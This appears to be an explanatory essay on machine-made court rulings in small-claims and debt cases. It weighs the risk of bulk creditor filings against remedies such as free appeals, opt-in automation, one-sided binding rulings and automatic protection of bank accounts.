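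Some evidence for this comes from the Los Angeles tool for default judgments, although it only assists human reviewers. In preliminary evaluations, reviewers made 53% fewer errors and took 33% less time when they used the tool, according to Pew Charitable Trusts.

The reply is also convincing in the case of people who bring their own claims. Buckland argues that AI could make justice more accessible to the many people who can't afford a lawyer. For a tenant who would otherwise give up her deposit, an imperfect machine hearing is better than none.

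The case for machine rulings is less convincing for people who are sued and don't answer. They won't attend a machine's hearing either, so a machine would serve them better than a court that rubber-stamps claims only if it were built to examine the creditor's evidence more strictly. Germany's system doesn't examine that evidence.

### Cheap rulings and bulk claims

Critics of automation can answer that courts could serve poorer people better than they do now by hiring more judges, and that a cheap machine gives governments a reason not to pay for them. If only people with large claims wait 41 weeks for a hearing, ministers will hear about those delays but may hear very little about a machine that mishandles small claims.

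There is little evidence for the prediction that machine justice would fall mainly on poorer people. *We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It* (2025) makes a similar prediction, that private arbitration by machine will gradually absorb much of what public courts now do. The paper comes from the makers of Arbitrus, a private AI arbitrator, who have reason to exaggerate because they are selling it, but a government short of money might welcome the same outcome. However, governments have underfunded small claims courts even where machines played no part.

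The effect on creditors is easier to work out. Imagine a company that owns 10,000 old debts and expects to collect an average of $90 from each judgment. If a lawsuit costs $100, it sues nobody. If machine rulings cut the cost to $50, it sues all 10,000 people and expects to make $400,000. The audit in Los Angeles found major defects in 4% of claims. At that rate, 400 people who shouldn't lose would now be at risk of a judgment.

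Creditors have expanded their filings without machine judges. LVNV Funding, which buys old debts, filed nearly five times as many cases in 2025 as in 2019 in the four states with data, according to Pew Charitable Trusts. Unpaid judgments also grow. Massachusetts adds 12% interest a year, so someone who can't pay a $1,000 judgment owes another $120 after the first year.

Courts could still become faster. They could charge bulk claimants enough to pay for a proper check of each claim, while keeping the fee low for a tenant who files once. The slightly higher fee might deter a company from filing 10,000 doubtful claims without making 10,000 sound ones unprofitable.

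### Remedies that courts have tried

Free appeals have been tried the longest. Neither a German objection nor a tribunal appeal under Australia's Robodebt scheme cost anything, yet few people seem to have used them. Removing fees doesn't help people who never open the letter, but it is still worth doing, and Pew Charitable Trusts recommends that American states drop the fees and formal requirements for answering a debt claim.

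Another remedy is to automate a case only if the weaker party chooses it. The AI Arbitrator comes closest, since both sides must agree, but Maclachlan quotes the American Arbitration Association's chief executive as saying it had only one case in February 2026. England's automatic conviction also requires the defendant's agreement, but has no known cases. Choice protects people well if they understand it, but it can't work for ordinary debts, because a debtor could block the claim by not choosing automation. Poorer people may also choose the machine because it is all they can afford. Maclachlan mentions a version of this risk in which parties with less money give up privacy for a lower price.

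A more interesting idea is a machine ruling that binds only the business. In a dispute between a tenant and a company landlord, the company must pay if the machine rules for the tenant, but she can ignore a ruling against her and go to court. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service, which handles complaints against banks and insurers, has a similar rule with human decision-makers. Its final decision binds the company only if the customer accepts it. There is no clear sign that anyone has tried this with a machine.

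The rule would have to be different for debt claims, because a creditor gains nothing from a ruling that the debtor can ignore. The machine could be allowed to reject a creditor's claim but not to grant it. It would automatically reject claims that were too old or lacked a contract, and a person would have to approve the rest. Creditors could appeal against rejections, and they have the lawyers to do so. This would extend what the German and Estonian programs do already, which is to reject applications on formal grounds. It would save less money than full automation, since a person would still have to review most claims.

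The last proposal is to give rich and poor the same procedure, so that influential people would also suffer from its faults and complain about them. Germany formally does this, since its payment orders have no upper limit and a restaurant chain can receive one as easily as a cleaner. But the chain has an accounts department that will notice the letter, while the cleaner may miss it. China does the opposite by removing the ordinary appeal only for small claims.

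All four remedies give the least help to people who do not respond, and some American states have begun to protect them more directly. In 2026 Virginia became the 14th state to automatically shield some of the money in a debtor's bank account. It protects $1,000, and the debtor does not have to come to court. Virginia and Washington also passed laws that year requiring creditors to file proof of the debt and courts to verify it. The bank account rule is crude and does not address whether the judgment was right, but a machine can apply it without error, and it protects the cleaner's rent money even if she never opened the letter.
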